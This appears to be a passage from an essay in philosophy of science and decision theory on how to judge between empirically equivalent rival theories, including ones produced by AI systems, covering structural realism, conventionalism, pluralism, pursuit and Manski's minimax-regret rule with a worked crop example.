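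Describing both theories so abstractly that their equations no longer conflict would reconcile them, but could remove almost all their content. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman showed that a purely abstract description contains almost no information. Suppose a theory consists only of the claim that some relation arranges four unobservable things in a row. Any four things, such as a cup, a shoe, a tree and a moon, can be listed in some order, and the relation "comes earlier on this list" then arranges them in a row. The theory is therefore true of them, and it could be false only if the world contained fewer than four things.

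The philosophers William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman concluded that on such a view "all theories with the same observational consequences will be equally true". Structural realism would then give no more guidance than the predictions do. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi reply that a theory's claims concern natural relations, which mark real similarities or causes, rather than arbitrary lists. This reply may rescue structural realism in general, but it helps less with an AI's theory built on unfamiliar quantities, because people may disagree about whether those quantities are natural, as with Goodman's "grue".

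### Believing the common core

A structural realist who can't choose between Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics could believe only the mathematics they share, mainly Schrödinger's equation. This is one way of believing only the common core, which is whatever the rival theories agree on, whether an equation, an entity or a prediction.

The case for this is arithmetic. If the two theories each have a 45 per cent chance of being true, as before, any claim that follows from both has at least a 90 per cent chance, while a claim that follows from only one is guaranteed only a 45 per cent chance.

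The core of claims that all the rivals share shrinks as rivals are added. Tycho and Copernicus agree that the planets circle the Sun, but Ptolemy does not, so adding his system leaves little in the core beyond the claim that the Moon circles the Earth. An AI system that produced hundreds of rivals might leave no core at all. But a rival should lower our confidence in a claim only in proportion to how probable the rival is. If a new theory with a 1 per cent chance of being true denies a claim in the core, that claim's probability falls by about one percentage point, so we need not abandon it.

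A harder problem is that the core two theories share may not work as a theory on its own. Schrödinger's equation usually turns a definite starting state into a combination of possible measurement results, but physicists see only one result. The standard theory adds collapse to explain the single result, and Bohm's adds particles. Someone who believes only the shared equation can't explain it unless they adopt the many-worlds interpretation, which keeps the equation and holds that every result occurs. But many-worlds is a third theory, so adopting it means believing more than what the other two share.

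### Treating the choice as a convention

All of these positions assume that there is a fact about which theory is right. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré denied this about the geometry of space. Suppose that surveyors measure a triangle between three mountaintops with light rays and find that its angles add up to 180 degrees. They could conclude that space obeys Euclid's geometry and that light travels in straight lines. They could also conclude that space is curved, so that the true sum is more than 180 degrees, and that some force bends the light just enough to make the measured sum 180. A measurement tests only the combination of a geometry and a theory of light. Poincaré concluded that people choose a geometry by convention, for its simplicity and convenience.

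Once the surveyors have decided that light follows Euclid's straight lines, their measurements still limit what else they can claim. If an AI's theory described flat space with a distorting force, and ours described curved space without one, a conventionalist would treat the choice between them much like a choice of units.

Poincaré expected physicists to keep Euclid's geometry forever because it was the simplest. They gave it up for Einstein's general relativity, whose more complicated geometry made the rest of physics simpler. This doesn't necessarily undermine his argument that geometry is a convention, since physicists may simply have adopted a more convenient one. His argument is weaker where it moves from "no experiment can settle this" to "there is no fact about this". There seems to be a fact about whether time is a circle, even though nobody could find out. A conventionalist about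 Bohm's theory would likewise have to say that there is no fact about whether an electron went through the left slit or the right.

### Keeping several theories

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang sees less need to choose. In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), he argues that a science should actively maintain several systems of practice, meaning theories together with their methods and aims. Different systems may succeed at different tasks, and scientists working in one can borrow from another or use it to correct their own. Satellite navigation, for example, combines Newton's mechanics for the orbits, quantum mechanics for the atomic clocks and relativity for correcting the clocks' rates.

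Chang thinks that chemists gave up phlogiston too early. In the 18th century many of them believed that burning bodies release this substance, whereas Antoine Lavoisier held that they combine with oxygen. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another by holding that they are all rich in phlogiston, and Lavoisier's theory had no explanation to replace this one. The two theories also agreed more than their entities suggest, since both treated burning, breathing and the rusting of metals as the same kind of process, and smelting as the reverse.

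Two contradictory theories can't both be true, but Chang's pluralism recommends using both, which is different from believing both. Its main difficulty is that researchers, laboratories and students are limited, while a system like Theorizer can write thousands of theories. Pluralists therefore need a way to decide which theories deserve support.

Science has several goals besides truth, and Tulodziecki proposes that a quality such as explanatory power or scope counts in a theory's favour only when it helps to achieve a goal that scientists currently have. In real controversies every serious theory has some of these qualities, so citing them rarely settles which theory to accept. Tulodziecki therefore thinks a tie should sometimes be left unresolved. By this standard, an AI's theory would be worth keeping if it helped scientists with a current problem, even if it didn't prove better than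 ours.

### Working on a theory without believing it

A researcher can have good reason to work on a theory that is probably false. If a theory has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a major discovery and takes a year to investigate, someone should probably investigate it, but nobody should believe it yet. Philosophers call this kind of work pursuit. Even when two theories are equally believable, one may be more worth pursuing because it is more likely to lead to new discoveries.

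The physicist Richard Feynman argued in his 1965 Nobel lecture that theories with the same predictions are scientifically indistinguishable but "not psychologically identical when trying to move from that base into the unknown", because each suggests different changes.

The two theories of a weight on a spring show what he meant. The obvious way to modify the accepted theory, ma = −kx, is to change the force. In the theory with a size A and an angle θ that grows at the rate ω, the obvious changes are to make A shrink or to let ω depend on A. Making A shrink by the same percentage with each swing describes a spring slowed by friction. Letting ω fall as A grows describes a pendulum, which takes longer over wide swings. A physicist can also get both results from the accepted theory, by adding a drag force or by replacing x with the sine of an angle. But someone who started from A and θ would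 be more likely to wonder whether the rate of swing depends on the size.

Feynman's career supports the argument up to a point. He reformulated quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, in unusual ways, at one stage treating the positron (the electron's positively charged counterpart) as an electron moving backwards in time. His description was equivalent to the usual one, but his methods could make calculations much faster. After six months of calculating how electrons scatter off neutrons, a physicist named Slotnick had an answer only for the limiting case in which the electron transfers no momentum. Feynman worked out the general case in one evening.

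That shows that a second formulation can help with calculation. It is weaker evidence that such formulations lead to new laws, and Feynman admitted that his had not. He set out to find a theory without the infinities of the old one, and ended up with a better way of stating the old one. He also said that most of the ideas he developed along the way did not appear in the final result.

Feynman still thought physicists should keep several formulations in use. In *The Character of Physical Law*, as quoted by Today in Science History, he wrote that every good theorist knows "six or seven different theoretical representations for exactly the same physics". In the lecture, he allowed that this might be too much for one person and suggested that students cover the range as a group. He thought the truth probably lies in the fashionable direction, but if it doesn't, only someone trained in an unfashionable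 view is likely to find it. He called that person's choice a sacrifice because it will probably lead nowhere. Assigning some AI agents to the less popular theory would reduce that sacrifice, though people would still have to pay for the computing and check the results.

Bohm's theory, which led Bell to his theorem, would deserve some of this work even from people who think it false.

### Decisions when the theories match

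If two theories match on every possible observation, every action has the same observable results whichever is true. A choice that people judge only by those results can't depend on which theory they believe. An engineer who thinks the solar system is at rest in absolute space and one who thinks it is moving at a constant velocity should build the same bridge. Which theory is true could still matter to someone who cares about things nobody can observe. If two theories predicted the same behaviour in fish, but only one implied that fish feel pain, a fisherman might want to know which was true.

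A match on available tests is different, because people may act outside the tested range. Suppose y is the load on a cable that breaks at 9. At x = 2 both laws predict a load of 4, so the cable is safe under either. At x = 4 the accepted law predicts 8 and the rival 10.4, so whether to use the cable depends on which law is true.

One option is to average the predictions. Climate scientists often do this, because several dozen groups run different climate models and nobody has shown that one of them is best. The averaged prediction typically has a smaller error than the models do on average, but Manski points out that algebra alone can produce this result. Suppose two models predict 4 and 5 degrees of warming and the true figure is 3. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The averaged prediction, 4.5, has a squared error of 2.25. That is less than 2.5, even though both models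 predict too much warming and the first is more accurate by itself.

Manski would keep the predictions separate. A decision maker lists the credible theories and the available actions, and works out how well each action would turn out if each theory were true. The decision maker then discards any action that another action equals or beats under every theory, and beats under at least one. Several rules exist for choosing among the rest, and Manski favours minimax regret. An action's regret under a theory is how far it falls short of the best action under that theory. This rule means picking the action whose largest regret is smallest.

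For example, a farming cooperative has to choose a crop for an unusually warm year. Theory A is the accepted theory of how the crops grow, and theory B is an AI's theory whose predictions have matched A's in every past season.

| | Pays if A is true | Pays if B is true | Regret if A is true | Regret if B is true | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First crop | 100 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Second crop | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
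| Third crop | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Under this rule, the cooperative plants the third crop, although it isn't the best choice under either theory. If the cooperative can divide its land, it can reduce its maximum regret further. With a fifth of the land under the first crop and the rest under the third, it earns 68 if A is true and 48 if B is true, so its regret is 32 in both cases. Manski recommends diversifying in this way because it limits the damage from either mistake.

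A more cautious rule, maximin, chooses the action whose worst payoff is highest. It also chooses the third crop here, but the rules can disagree. If the third crop's payoff were only 10 under both theories, maximin would still choose it, since 10 is better than 0. But its largest regret would be 90, so minimax regret would choose the first crop.

Neither rule uses probabilities. That is their main attraction when nobody can assign probabilities credibly, and the main complaint of people who think a decision maker should always use them, however rough. If theory A has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the first crop has an average payoff of 90 and the third only 60. The first crop has the highest average payoff when A's chance is above 60 per cent, and the second when it is below 25 per cent. If each theory has a 50 per cent chance, the averages are 50, 40 and 60, so using probabilities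 leads to the same choice as the rules, the third crop.

A stranger feature of minimax regret, which the statistician Herman Chernoff criticised in 1954, is that adding an option nobody takes can change the choice between the others. Suppose the cooperative discovers a fourth crop, which loses 50 if A is true but pays 170 if B is true. The best possible result under B is now 170, so the largest regrets of the four crops become 170, 100, 110 and 150. The rule switches from the third crop to the second, though neither has changed and nobody will plant the fourth. Critics think the fourth crop should not affect this choice. A defender can reply that it does change how much the cooperative would lose by choosing wrongly.

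The rule also assumes that differences between payoffs are meaningful and that the list of theories includes the true one. Manski acknowledges that it does not protect against unconceived alternatives. It also does not give far-fetched theories less weight than plausible ones. If someone added a theory C, under which the three original crops paid 50, 50 and −100, the third crop's largest regret would rise to 150 and the rule would choose the first crop instead. An AI system that can produce endless rival theories could repeatedly change the decision in this way, so the cooperative has to judge which theories are credible before it applies the rule.

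Even then, Manski claims only that the resulting choice is reasonable, not that it is best. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson's remark that cases with a best decision rule are "rare and uninteresting". Someone who simply picked one theory could claim to have found the best action, but that claim would be only as well justified as the choice of theory.
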